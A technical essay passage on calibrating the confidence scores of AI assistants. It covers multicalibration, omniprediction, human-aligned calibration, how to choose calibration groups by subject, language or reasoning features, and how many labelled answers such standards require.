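The strength of the guarantee depends on the class of testers. In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) consider the extreme case in which the class includes every possible tester. The largest advantage then equals the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities, so passing means that predictions for individual cases are, on average, close to the true probabilities. With a few crude testers, passing can mean very little. For example, an assistant might pass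 by stating 65% for every law answer.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their positive results can be read, uncomfortably, as showing how to build an *incorrect* model that no efficient inspection can detect. If half of all answers are certain to be right and half certain to be wrong, but no feasible computation can separate them, then a model that gives every answer 50% meets the standard. I don't think there is a better score to ask for in that situation, though it would be odd to call 50% the true probability.

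The choice of testers can also focus a standard on the errors that matter most. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's obstacle detector, where missing a parked vehicle matters far more than missing some leaves. If the testers look for serious obstructions, a detector with an average error of 0.2 and a largest tester advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one with 0.1 on both measures. Someone setting a standard for an assistant could likewise include testers for drug doses and filing deadlines, and accept larger errors on film trivia.

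Testers may later gain information, such as by looking up the cases that an answer cites. Scores that used to pass may then fail, but the developer can correct the existing scores without starting over. Each correction of a failure that a tester finds brings the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is limited.

### When two passing predictors disagree

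Two predictors can both meet the standard and still give different confidence scores to the same answer. Suppose law answers divide equally among federal statutes, state statutes, federal case law and state case law. Predictor 1 distinguishes statutes from case law, and predictor 2 distinguishes federal from state law.

| Kind of answer | Accuracy | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 1, reconciled | Predictor 2, reconciled |
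|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statutes | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| State statutes | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Federal case law | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| State case law | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Both predictors are perfectly calibrated over law as a whole, yet they give the answer about the Texas deadline 84% and 55%. Roth and colleagues show that such a disagreement can't persist if both sides accept the same data. Their procedure takes the answers where the predictors differ by more than ε and splits them into two sets by which predictor is higher. On each set, the predictors' averages are at least ε apart, so at least one must be off by ε/2 or more. The procedure shifts the scores of the predictor with the larger error, judged by both how far off its average is and how large the set is, and then repeats.

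With ε = 0.1, the example takes three rounds. Predictor 2 moves from 0.55 to 0.76 on state statutes and from 0.75 to 0.58 on federal case law, and then predictor 1 moves from 0.46 to 0.58 on federal case law. Each shift lowers that predictor's Brier score by the set's share of answers times the square of the gap. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the process must end. Roth and colleagues prove that the predictors disagree on less than a share α of answers after at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial Brier scores rounds. The process needs a number of fresh labelled answers that grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), however complicated the predictors are.

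Reconciliation guarantees that the predictors will agree, but not that they will be accurate. In the table, the reconciled predictors are within 0.09 of each other everywhere, but both are too low on federal statutes and too high on state case law. The shifts can also make a predictor miscalibrated where it was calibrated before. Predictor 1 now averages 0.52 on case law, where accuracy is 0.46, so a developer would need to check the groups again afterwards.

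Close scores can still lead to different decisions. If a firm uses only answers scored at 80% or more, it will use answers about federal statutes under predictor 1 and reject them under predictor 2. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the procedure so that the predictors also agree on the best action in almost all cases.

A few disagreements will remain, and they still matter to the people whose cases are affected. Roth and colleagues suggest putting more effort into these cases, for example by sending them to a panel of experts, which is feasible because they are rare. They also describe a "contestable" model, which anyone can challenge by naming a group. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is wrong, the model must change. One modest set of reserved data can support a very large number of challenges. Allowing such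 challenges seems a practical addition to a standard for assistants, since users will think of groups that the developer did not.

### Answering or abstaining

The most common use of a confidence score is to decide whether to give the answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

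Take the 1,000 history and law answers again. One assistant states 80% throughout, which is calibrated only on average. A second states each domain's accuracy, 95% in history and 65% in law, and is multicalibrated on the two. A third also separates statutes (84%) from case citations (46%). These are their total points:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | 80% for everything | Scores by domain | Law split in two |
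|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 600 | 600 | 620 |
| 3 | 75% | 200 | 400 | 490 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 250 | 250 |

At a penalty of 3, the first assistant answers everything, gaining 400 points in history and losing 200 in law, where it should have abstained. At a penalty of 9, it abstains everywhere and misses the 250 points available in history. The same scores therefore lead it to answer too often at one penalty and too rarely at the other. Better scores change the result only when they move some answers across the threshold, which is why the domain scores gain nothing at a penalty of 1.

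Average calibration guarantees that someone who sees only the score can't do better than to apply the right threshold to it. Multicalibration extends this guarantee to people who also know which group an answer belongs to, and most users know whether they have asked about law.

### One score for many users

An assistant's developer can't know every user's penalty for errors. Omniprediction aims to train one predictor that works for all users despite their different penalties. Each user applies a simple rule to the predictor's score, such as a threshold, and does nearly as well as with whichever rule in a comparison class best suits that user's penalties. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Gopalan and co-authors, which proved that multicalibration on suitable groups is enough to achieve omniprediction.

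Later work found that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough too. Lu and colleagues credit this to the outcome-indistinguishability view of the problem, in which the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the labels were simulated from the scores. The scores would then be the true probabilities, so a user who acts on them could not do better with any rival rule.
2. The user's rule depends only on the score. If the scores are calibrated, the rule therefore performs about equally well on real and simulated labels.
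3. A rival rule may depend on other things, such as the domain. If the scores are multiaccurate on the groups that the rival rule picks out, it too performs about equally well on both kinds of label.

The user's rule must therefore do nearly as well as the rival on real labels. In the answer-or-abstain case, the groups needed are the sets of answers that each rival rule would release. The assistant that states 80% for everything fails on the group for the rule "answer only history questions", because its average confidence on those answers is 15 percentage points too low. At a penalty of 3, that rule scores 200 points more than the user's rule.

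The guarantee weakens as the penalty for a wrong answer, c, grows. Changing one answer from wrong to right is worth 1 + c points, which multiplies any error in the scores. At a penalty of 9, errors of 0.01 in both calibration and multiaccuracy allow a shortfall of up to 0.2 points per answer. Over 1,000 answers, that is up to 200 of the 250 points at stake in the table.

The guarantee also covers only the total over all users. The assistant in the earlier example states 0.6 and 0.8 equally often. In law, its answers are correct 70% of the time at either score, while elsewhere they are correct 50% of the time at 0.6 and 90% at 0.8. It meets calibrated multiaccuracy perfectly. At a penalty of 3, it releases the answers scored 0.8 and earns 100 points per 1,000 questions, more than any rule based on domain alone. But it gains 150 points outside law and loses 50 within it, so law users would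 do better to ignore it. Noarov and Roth call the version of the guarantee that holds for each group "panprediction".

### People with a view of their own

The decisions discussed so far depend on the score alone. But usually a person reads the answer and already has some idea of whether it is right. In experiments, people have struggled to know when to trust a calibrated score, and in some settings they made better decisions with an uncalibrated one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) offer an explanation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

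They assume that a sensible person becomes more willing to accept an answer as either the machine's confidence or their own rises. They then prove that there are situations in which the machine is perfectly calibrated, the person's confidence is informative, and every decision rule of this sensible kind falls short of the best one. Here is a small example, in which the four combinations are equally common and the entries are the share of answers that are right:

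| Paralegal's own confidence | Assistant states 0.6 | Assistant states 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The assistant is calibrated, since its answers are right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence and 80% of the time when it reports 80%. The paralegal's confidence is useful too, with accuracy of 60% when it is low and 80% when it is high. But when both are confident, accuracy is only 70%, perhaps because a familiar-looking precedent has misled them both. At a penalty of 3, the paralegal should accept the answers that exactly one of them is confident in, which are right 90% of the time, and reject the rest. This earns 120 points over 400 answers, but it means rejecting answers that both are confident in while accepting answers that only one is confident in. If the paralegal won't do that, the best policy is to accept everything except the answers that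 both doubt, which earns 100 points.

The remedy is to treat each level of the person's own confidence as a group and multicalibrate over those groups. The assistant would then state 0.3 or 0.9 when the paralegal is doubtful, and 0.9 or 0.7 when the paralegal is confident. A higher score always means a more accurate answer, so a simple threshold is optimal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that approximate multicalibration gives a nearly optimal rule of the sensible kind. However, the assistant must learn the user's confidence before it states its own. It must also adjust in the direction the correctness labels support, not simply towards what the user believes.

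The first evidence came from existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's help. People's confidence rose with the AI's. Their judgements with help beat the AI's only on the city photographs, where their confidence and the AI's were best aligned. This comparison is weak because the tasks differ in many other ways. On incomes, the worst-aligned task, people with help came within 0.1 percentage points of the AI on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. They fell 4.7 points short on paintings, even though that task was better aligned.

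In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) later tested the idea directly with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design, but the researchers biased which cards people saw so that players' own confidence fitted the AI's well in two groups and badly in a third.

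When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two well-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third group. The third group's AI had the lowest measured ECE of the three, at 0.036, so better average calibration did not make it more useful. However, the groups saw differently biased cards, which might explain part of the gap.

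The fairer test of multicalibration kept the biased cards and corrected only the AI's scores, using data from 302 of the recruits. The largest misalignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while the ECE barely changed. Players' final guess was the best one about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong among players who had started with the best guess and weak among those who had not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data and a finer correction, since their correction used only four levels of human confidence and five bins of AI confidence within each level.

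## Choosing the groups

Multicalibration requires calibration only for the groups that somebody has listed. If those are history and law, an assistant can meet the standard and still be far too confident about tax, in Swahili, or whenever it has guessed between two answers. Groups can also be defined by something other than subject, such as the players' own confidence levels in the card-game experiment.

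### What can count as a group

Detommaso and colleagues allow any group that the operator can recognise when the assistant answers. A group can be defined by the subject, the language, the length of the answer, facts about the user or the original confidence score.

Developers can't group users' questions by measured difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) rated exam questions by how often up to 5,226 other models got them wrong. That works well for research, but nobody has those error rates for a question that a user has just typed, so a developer who wants a "hard questions" group has to predict difficulty from the text.

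Subject labels raise a similar problem. Benchmark questions come with them, but a classifier has to label users' questions, so the guarantee covers whatever the classifier labels as law and holds only loosely for real legal questions. Suppose 10% of answers are really about law, and the classifier's mistakes, in both directions, amount to 2% of all answers. Even if confidence is exactly right on the classifier's group, it could be off by as much as 20 percentage points on average in law (0.02 divided by 0.10). That worst case requires confidence to be completely wrong on every misclassified answer, but errors may still be larger on those answers because unusual questions are probably harder both to classify and to answer.

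### Too few groups, or too many

Using too few groups can hide opposite errors that cancel within a group, while using too many leaves few answers in each cell (one group at one confidence value). Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled answers, spread evenly over ten confidence values, and true accuracy is about 80%. With ten separate groups of equal size, each cell has 100 answers, and its observed accuracy will typically be off by 4 percentage points. With 200 groups, each cell has five answers and the typical error is 18 points, so a correction fitted to one cell mostly adds noise.

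Overlapping groups ease this problem because each answer counts towards every group it belongs to. For example, 39 topics and 10 yes-or-no properties make 49 groups, or 490 cells with 10 confidence values. Crossing every topic with every property would add 390 groups and 3,900 cells.

The drawback is that calibration on "medicine" and on "Swahili" doesn't guarantee calibration on medical questions in Swahili, just as making the scores right on average for law and for medicine didn't fix them for malpractice. Any combination that matters has to be listed as its own group.

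### Subjects, clusters and yes-or-no questions

A list of subjects is the obvious place to start, because anyone can understand a promise about medical answers and complain if the assistant breaks it. The list can come from a benchmark, a library catalogue or a model. Detommaso and colleagues had a model write 23 overlapping categories based on questions from their datasets, including algebra, historical facts, common misconceptions and hypothetical scenarios. The model then picked the most likely categories for each question. For MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the model merged the official subjects into fewer, overlapping ones, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. Using the model's labels reduced calibration error on the official subjects.

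Subject lists are limited because an assistant's errors may not follow subject boundaries. A developer can instead use a program to group similar questions. The program turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then looks for clusters among the embeddings.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) describe one such method. They reduced each embedding to 20 numbers, tried between 2 and 60 overlapping clusters, and chose the number with a formula that rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. A question joined every cluster for which its membership probability was at least the average. They fitted the clusters on a separate sample and then fixed them, so the answers used for calibration did not influence the groups.

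On MMLU, this gave 39 groups, and 38% of questions belonged to more than one. The clusters made sense. One, for example, contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones. But the researchers had to name the clusters afterwards, using keywords and example questions. Clustering takes less work because it needs no subject labels, but a group known only as "cluster 17" is hard to use in a public standard. The clusters also depend on the sample that produced them, so they may fit a different set of questions badly.

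Questions can be clustered by confidence as well as meaning. Detommaso and colleagues fitted their clusters to the embeddings and the original confidence score together, so that questions in a cluster were similar in both.

Yes-or-no questions are more flexible. A model can check whether a question needs high-school knowledge, involves mathematics or is ambiguous, and the questions with each property form a group. People can understand these groups, and adding one requires writing only a sentence. Labeling requires an extra model call, which makes the assistant slower and more expensive, and the labels' accuracy depends on the model that assigns them.

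### The language of the question

Language is easy to detect, and calibration can differ a great deal between languages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of small open models on human-translated exam questions in 15 languages. These are six of the results:

| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
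| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

Training data seems to explain some of this. The gap is much smaller for Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, than for Qwen2.5, which was trained on text in 29. On a reading test in 122 language variants, LLaMA3 also had better Brier scores in languages with more pages on the web.

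"Other languages" is itself too coarse a group. LLaMA3's ECE was 0.08 in Yoruba and 0.42 in Chinese. In Yoruba the model was close to guessing, with only 27% of four-option questions right, and its ECE was low because its confidence was suitably low too.

The direction of the errors also matters. LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. Zhou and colleagues fitted one rising curve from confidence to accuracy for all languages together. This cut Aya's average ECE from 0.244 to 0.092, but LLaMA3's only from 0.224 to 0.202, because a shared curve can't raise confidence in one language and leave it alone in another. When they corrected each language separately and took confidence from better-calibrated layers inside the model, average ECE fell to 0.035 for Aya and 0.031 for LLaMA3. Some of that gain came from the change of layers, so the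 figures overstate the benefit of grouping by language.

Most of these figures use the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, and stated percentages may be less reliable. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports wider gaps between languages, and less predictable variation, for confidence expressed in words than for scores computed from the model's probabilities or from repeated sampling. Zhou and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.269 in English and an average of 0.411 in other languages when LLaMA3 answered open-ended questions and rated its own confidence.

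Grimbly found that correcting confidence separately for each of 16 African languages reduced the ECE but didn't help identify which answers a model should withhold. To keep to its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language exam questions, both before and after the correction. The share didn't change because this kind of correction stretches or shifts all of a language's scores but keeps them in the same order, and that order separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% of the time in the African languages, where chance would be 50%.

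Some of that difference may come from the questions being harder for the models rather than from worse confidence. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference almost disappeared. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of it remained, but the models were also less accurate in the African languages, so the cause is still unclear. Either way, a language group can correct the general level of confidence in a language, but a developer needs groups that divide the answers in some other way to separate right answers from wrong ones within that language.

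### Groups from the written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often contains clues about whether the answer is right. Fedorova and colleagues used these clues to group answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and the short-answer sets TriviaQA and PopQA. In a separate call, they asked the same model whether each answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" as the starting score.

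A second model, Gemma4-31B, then read the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. It saw neither the original question nor the correct answer. Of the 14,609 pieces of reasoning in the test data:

- 7,723 expressed uncertainty about the answer or about a fact behind it
- 6,566 treated at least two answers or interpretations as plausible
- 3,940 took back or revised an earlier claim
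- 2,414 checked a step in some independent way
- 402 ended with a contradiction unresolved

One cell shows why this helps. After a correction that used only topics, Fedorova and colleagues looked at the computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the cell appeared well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% otherwise, although average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

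These percentages are 17 right out of 34 and 48 right out of 53. The samples are small, and the researchers chose the cell as an illustration, but a 40-point gap is too large to attribute to chance at these sample sizes.

The wider results point the same way. The table gives Brier scores on test answers, with standard errors of about 0.004 for the corrected scores:

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
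|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. On the first three benchmarks, nearly all the benefit of grouping came from the reasoning groups. On PopQA, where the model was right only 21% of the time, topics were more useful.

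The reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, even when the correction used no topic labels. On MMLU, the gASCE of the worst topic was 0.061 with a single correction for all answers, 0.031 with topic groups and 0.029 with reasoning groups. Reasoning groups probably help because the same mistake recurs across topics. In all six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues plotted, a single correction left confidence too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't, so correcting for expressed uncertainty helps in all six.

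Topic groups are still necessary. On PopQA, the worst topic had a gASCE of 0.192 with reasoning groups, which is a typical gap of 44 points. With topic groups it was 0.090, or 30 points, which is still bad.

Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for listing a group. A group is externally important if people need accurate confidence on it, as they do for medicine, whether or not it helps predict errors. A group is internally important if it contains information about the score's errors that the other groups don't. For example, people don't specifically need calibrated confidence on "answers whose reasoning contains a retraction", but including that group may improve the scores that a patient sees.

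A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. This matters less here because the method needs only a stable link between visible features of the text and errors in the score. The developer also never trains the model on these groups, so the groups give it no incentive to write misleading reasoning. But if other training changed how the model writes, the link could weaken, and the developer would then have to refit the correction.

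The choice of labelling model matters too. On MMLU, the combined groups gave a Brier score of 0.112 with Gemma4-31B as the labeller, 0.121 when Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, and 0.124 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. All three beat topics alone, which gave 0.127. Another method needed much less compute because it used no labelling model. It measured the length of the reasoning and counted phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". It achieved about 60% of the improvement on the first three benchmarks and about a fifth on PopQA. For an assistant with heavy traffic, this method may well be the better choice.

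### Why more groups can make the scores worse

Adding a group makes the standard stricter and often leads to better scores, but improvement isn't guaranteed. The usual procedure finds the cell where a correction would reduce the Brier score most, replaces the confidence score there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until every group is within tolerance.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding a group can improve the final Brier score only if the group is internally important, meaning that either a correction on it is at some point worth more than any correction on the old groups, or the scores are still miscalibrated on it at the end. Otherwise the procedure makes the same corrections as it would without the group.

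Even an informative group can do harm, as an example from Fedorova and colleagues shows. In a version with subjects filled in, three kinds of question are equally common, and the only group at first is chemistry. The procedure then runs again with "all answers" as a second group.

| Kind of question | True accuracy | Starting score | Corrected on chemistry | Corrected on chemistry and all answers |
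|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, recall | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Chemistry, calculation | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brier score | | 0.560 | 0.133 | 0.320 |

With chemistry alone, the procedure corrects the two kinds of chemistry question separately, because they start with different scores. When "all answers" is also on the list, the most valuable first step is to correct everything scored 0.2, which covers the recall and biology questions. Their average accuracy is 0.8, the score that calculation questions already have, so all three kinds now share one score. No group separates recall from calculation, so the procedure can't give them different scores again. The remaining errors are within the example's loose tolerance. With no tolerance, the procedure would end at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Those scores are perfectly calibrated on both groups, but their Brier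 score is 0.247, still much worse than with chemistry alone.

Adding a group that separates recall from calculation would be a better remedy than leaving out the "all answers" group, which overall calibration depends on. A developer should also compare Brier scores on fresh data before and after adding a group.

A lower Brier score can also come with a worse result for one group. Fedorova and colleagues repeated their experiment on a safety task, predicting whether people would judge a response unsafe. Adding fifteen questions about the reasoning to the topic groups cut the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102, but the worst topic's gASCE rose from 0.068 to 0.106. With ten questions, the Brier score was 0.106 and the worst topic's gASCE was 0.062. The rise with fifteen could be chance, given standard errors of about 0.02, but someone responsible for that topic would want to know about it before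 using the fifteen questions.

### Searching for regions of error

All the groups so far depend on somebody guessing where the errors might be. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead search for them, with no list of groups to start from. Their method learns a map on which nearby questions have similar errors:

1. A small neural network gives each question a position on the map. Its input is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the language model has computed by the end of the prompt.
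2. For each question, the method averages the signed errors (correctness label minus confidence) of the questions around it, with more weight on the nearest. A positive average means underconfidence and a negative one means overconfidence.
3. Training pushes these local averages as far from zero as possible. If overconfident and underconfident answers sit side by side, their errors cancel, so the network learns to move them apart.
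4. A penalty applies to any question with too few neighbours. Without it, the network could isolate every question, and each "average" would be a single right or wrong answer.

The first test used artificial data with three clusters, in which confidence was too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. Overall calibration looked nearly perfect, but the errors on the learned map had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

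They then applied it to 12 base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Base models have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The four datasets were MMLU, MMLU-Pro, a set of medical exam questions, and a set of human preferences between two responses, where the model's confidence was its probability that people preferred the first. For each of the 48 pairings of model and dataset, they compared the overall calibration error with the error in the worse of two regions, one where the map showed overconfidence and one where it showed underconfidence.

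In 18 pairings, the error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region contained 41% of the test examples on average, so the overall figure is misleading for a large part of the data. But on the medical questions, the Qwen and Gemma models had almost no such gap.

A method that searches for bad regions will find some by luck, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reran the whole search on shuffled labels for six of the pairings. The real gap was larger in all six. It was 0.124 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, against an average of 0.025 with shuffled labels, and 0.135 for Qwen3-8B on the preference data, against 0.063. Because shuffled labels can produce a gap as large as 0.063, the count of 18 may include a few pairings whose gaps are mostly due to chance. Repeated runs with different random starting points agreed on the direction of the error for 79% to 91% of examples.

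In several model families, errors varied more across questions as the models grew larger. The researchers suggest that ability improves unevenly, so confidence becomes accurate in some areas while errors persist or grow in others. If so, better models won't remove the need for groups. But the evidence comes only from fairly small models, and the hidden gaps don't always grow with size. On the preference data, the gap rose from 0.083 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.135 in the largest, but it fell from about 0.11 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama to almost none in the 8-billion-parameter one.

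Regions on the map can serve as groups because the network can place a new question in a region as soon as it arrives. But computing the regions requires access to the model's hidden states, which most outside auditors don't have. The regions also have no names. On MMLU-Pro, each one contained a mixture of subjects, so sorting questions by subject would not have revealed them, and the map doesn't show what the questions in a region have in common. Such a search is probably most useful for suggesting groups. A developer can read examples from the worst region, look for a pattern, describe it in a yes-or-no question and test the resulting group on fresh answers.

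### A group list for a general assistant

Here is what a first list might look like for an assistant that answers questions on any subject:

| Groups | Number | How the operator decides membership | Reason for listing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1 | Automatic | Overall calibration |
| Subjects, such as medicine, law, history and programming | 12 | A classifier reads the question, and several subjects may apply | Owed to users |
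| Drug doses, medicines for children, filing deadlines, case citations | 4 | The same classifier | Owed to users |
| English, the next seven most common languages, and all others together | 9 | A language detector | Owed to users |
| Medicine and law in languages other than English | 2 | Subject and language labels combined | Owed to users |
| The user asks for a source, asks for an exact figure, or has disputed the previous answer | 3 | Yes-or-no questions about the conversation | Better scores |
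| The reasoning expresses uncertainty, weighs two answers, revises a claim, or checks a step | 4 | Yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, or phrase counts | Better scores |

That makes 35 groups and, with ten confidence values, 350 cells. The rare groups will need extra labelled answers. The developer should drop any of the last seven groups that doesn't lower the Brier score on fresh data, or that makes calibration clearly worse in a group owed to users. The other 28 stay on the list even if they don't lower the Brier score.

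Developers can use data to decide which of the last seven groups to keep, but deciding which groups users are owed takes a judgement about whose errors count. Languages in the list above were chosen by traffic, so a language with 0.1% of the assistant's use goes into "all others", where its speakers may get confidence that is right only on average over dozens of languages. Children's medicines have their own group because of the harm a mistake could do, although few people ask about them. Film trivia has no group of its own, on the assumption that errors there don't matter much, though film historians may disagree.

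Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' approach protects every group that a small decision tree can pick out. Nobody has to list the groups, but somebody still has to choose which facts the trees can use. If language isn't one of them, the standard protects speakers of a particular language only by accident.

Developers have good commercial reasons to choose the score-improving groups well, but much less reason to list a small group on which their assistant does badly, because listing it makes the standard harder to meet. It would therefore make sense for a regulator, or a large customer such as a hospital, to write the part of the list that users are owed, and for users to be able to propose additions, as in the contestable model that Roth and colleagues describe.

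## How many labelled answers it takes

A developer can only correct confidence scores using answers that somebody has already judged right or wrong. In law and medicine, a professional may have to do the judging, so the number of labels a developer can afford often limits how strict a standard it can meet.

### A budget for 200 cells

Suppose an assistant covers 20 domains that don't overlap and uses ten confidence values, which makes 200 cells. To estimate an accuracy near 0.8 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 246 labels:

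1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If the cells fill evenly, the total is 49,200 labels. At ten minutes per answer, that is 8,200 hours. Accepting an error of 0.10 cuts the total to about 12,300, and reducing the number of confidence values from ten to five halves it. Cells with accuracy near 95% need 73 labels each, but those near 50% need 384.

Most of these labels are needed to keep the ten confidence values. A developer who only wanted to pass could give every answer in a domain the same confidence, the domain's average accuracy, which takes 20 × 246 = 4,920 labels. The other 44,280 labels let the assistant keep distinguishing its more confident answers from its less confident ones within each domain.

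In practice, some cells fill more slowly than others. If one answer in 1,000 is about medicines for children, a random sample needs 2.46 million labelled answers to put 246 in each of that group's ten cells, and more if some confidence values are rare. But the developer knows an answer's group and score before anyone judges it, so they can search a log of past answers for each cell and label only 246 of them. The log still needs 2.46 million answers, but most of them don't need labels. The developer must choose at random within each cell, and not just take answers that users complained about, because those are wrong more often than the rest. To measure calibration over all answers, the developer must also weight each cell by its share of normal use.

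Overlapping groups need fewer labels, because each labelled answer counts towards every group it belongs to. The 35 groups suggested for a general assistant have 350 cells, which would take 86,100 labels if the groups were disjoint. But nearly every answer belongs to at least three groups (all answers, a subject and a language), so in the best case about 28,700 labels would be enough.

With 246 labels per cell, each estimate also has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05, so about ten of the 200 will be. To be 95% confident that all 200 are within 0.05, the developer needs about 860 labels per cell, or 172,000 in total. With 2,000 cells, the figure per cell rises only to about 1,140. More groups mean more chances of an unlucky estimate, but a modest increase in labels per cell makes up for it, which is why the number of groups enters the theory through its logarithm.

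### How the number grows with the target error

Theorists ask how many labels the best possible method needs to bring the error down to ε, whatever the true pattern of right and wrong answers. They measure the error with the formulas for the four levels, which average over all answers.

Plain calibration is cheap because a learner can state the overall accuracy for every answer, and estimating one average to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels. Multiaccuracy takes about the logarithm of the number of groups divided by ε², as *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* shows. The two stricter standards need that many labels plus a second term, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* and Lu and colleagues worked out in 2026:

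| Standard | Growth | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε^-2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | ε^-5/2 | 316 | 1,789 | 100,000 | 5.7 times |
| Multicalibration | ε^-3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 8 times |
| Added to the last two rows for 35 groups | ln(35)/ε² | 356 | 1,422 | 35,600 | 4 times |

The figures in the table are rates rather than budgets, because they leave out constant factors and some logarithms, which can be large. Even for plain calibration at ε = 0.05, the table gives 400 labels where the hand calculation gave 246, and the figures for the stricter standards could be off by much more. The last column is the most useful because constant factors cancel when we compare two targets.

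The number of labels needed for swap multicalibration grows at the same rate as for ordinary multicalibration, apart from logarithmic factors, so the stricter standard requires few extra labels. Using the average squared gap gives a rate of ε^-3/2, which looks slower only because error is measured on a different scale. For example, a squared error of 0.01 and an absolute error of 0.1 both give 1,000.

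The three main rows differ because each standard can require the learner to estimate a different number of separate accuracies. Estimating each one to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels. The number of accuracies is one for plain calibration, about 1/√ε for calibrated multiaccuracy, and about 1/ε for multicalibration. With ε = 0.01, that means one, about 10 and about 100 accuracies, each needing about 10,000 labels.

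### A staircase of accuracies

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration can require 1/ε separate accuracies. A learner can usually give many kinds of answer the same score, but the proof uses a case in which such pooling fails.

Suppose an assistant answers *m* equally common kinds of question, ordered from hardest to easiest, so that its accuracy rises in steps along the list. The kinds come in pairs. The learner knows the accuracy on the first kind in each pair and has to find out whether the accuracy on the second is the same or slightly higher. With 16 kinds and accuracies starting at 25%, each pair could be 1.6 percentage points above the last, and each hidden rise would be 0.4 points.

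The proof then has four steps:

1. Take all the answers that receive one particular score. The score is too high for the harder kinds among them and too low for the easier ones, and because the staircase only rises, the switch happens at a single point. If the groups can separate the kinds below that point from those above it, the two errors can't cancel. A learner that scores two neighbouring kinds at 65%, when their accuracies are 60% and 70%, will then fail.
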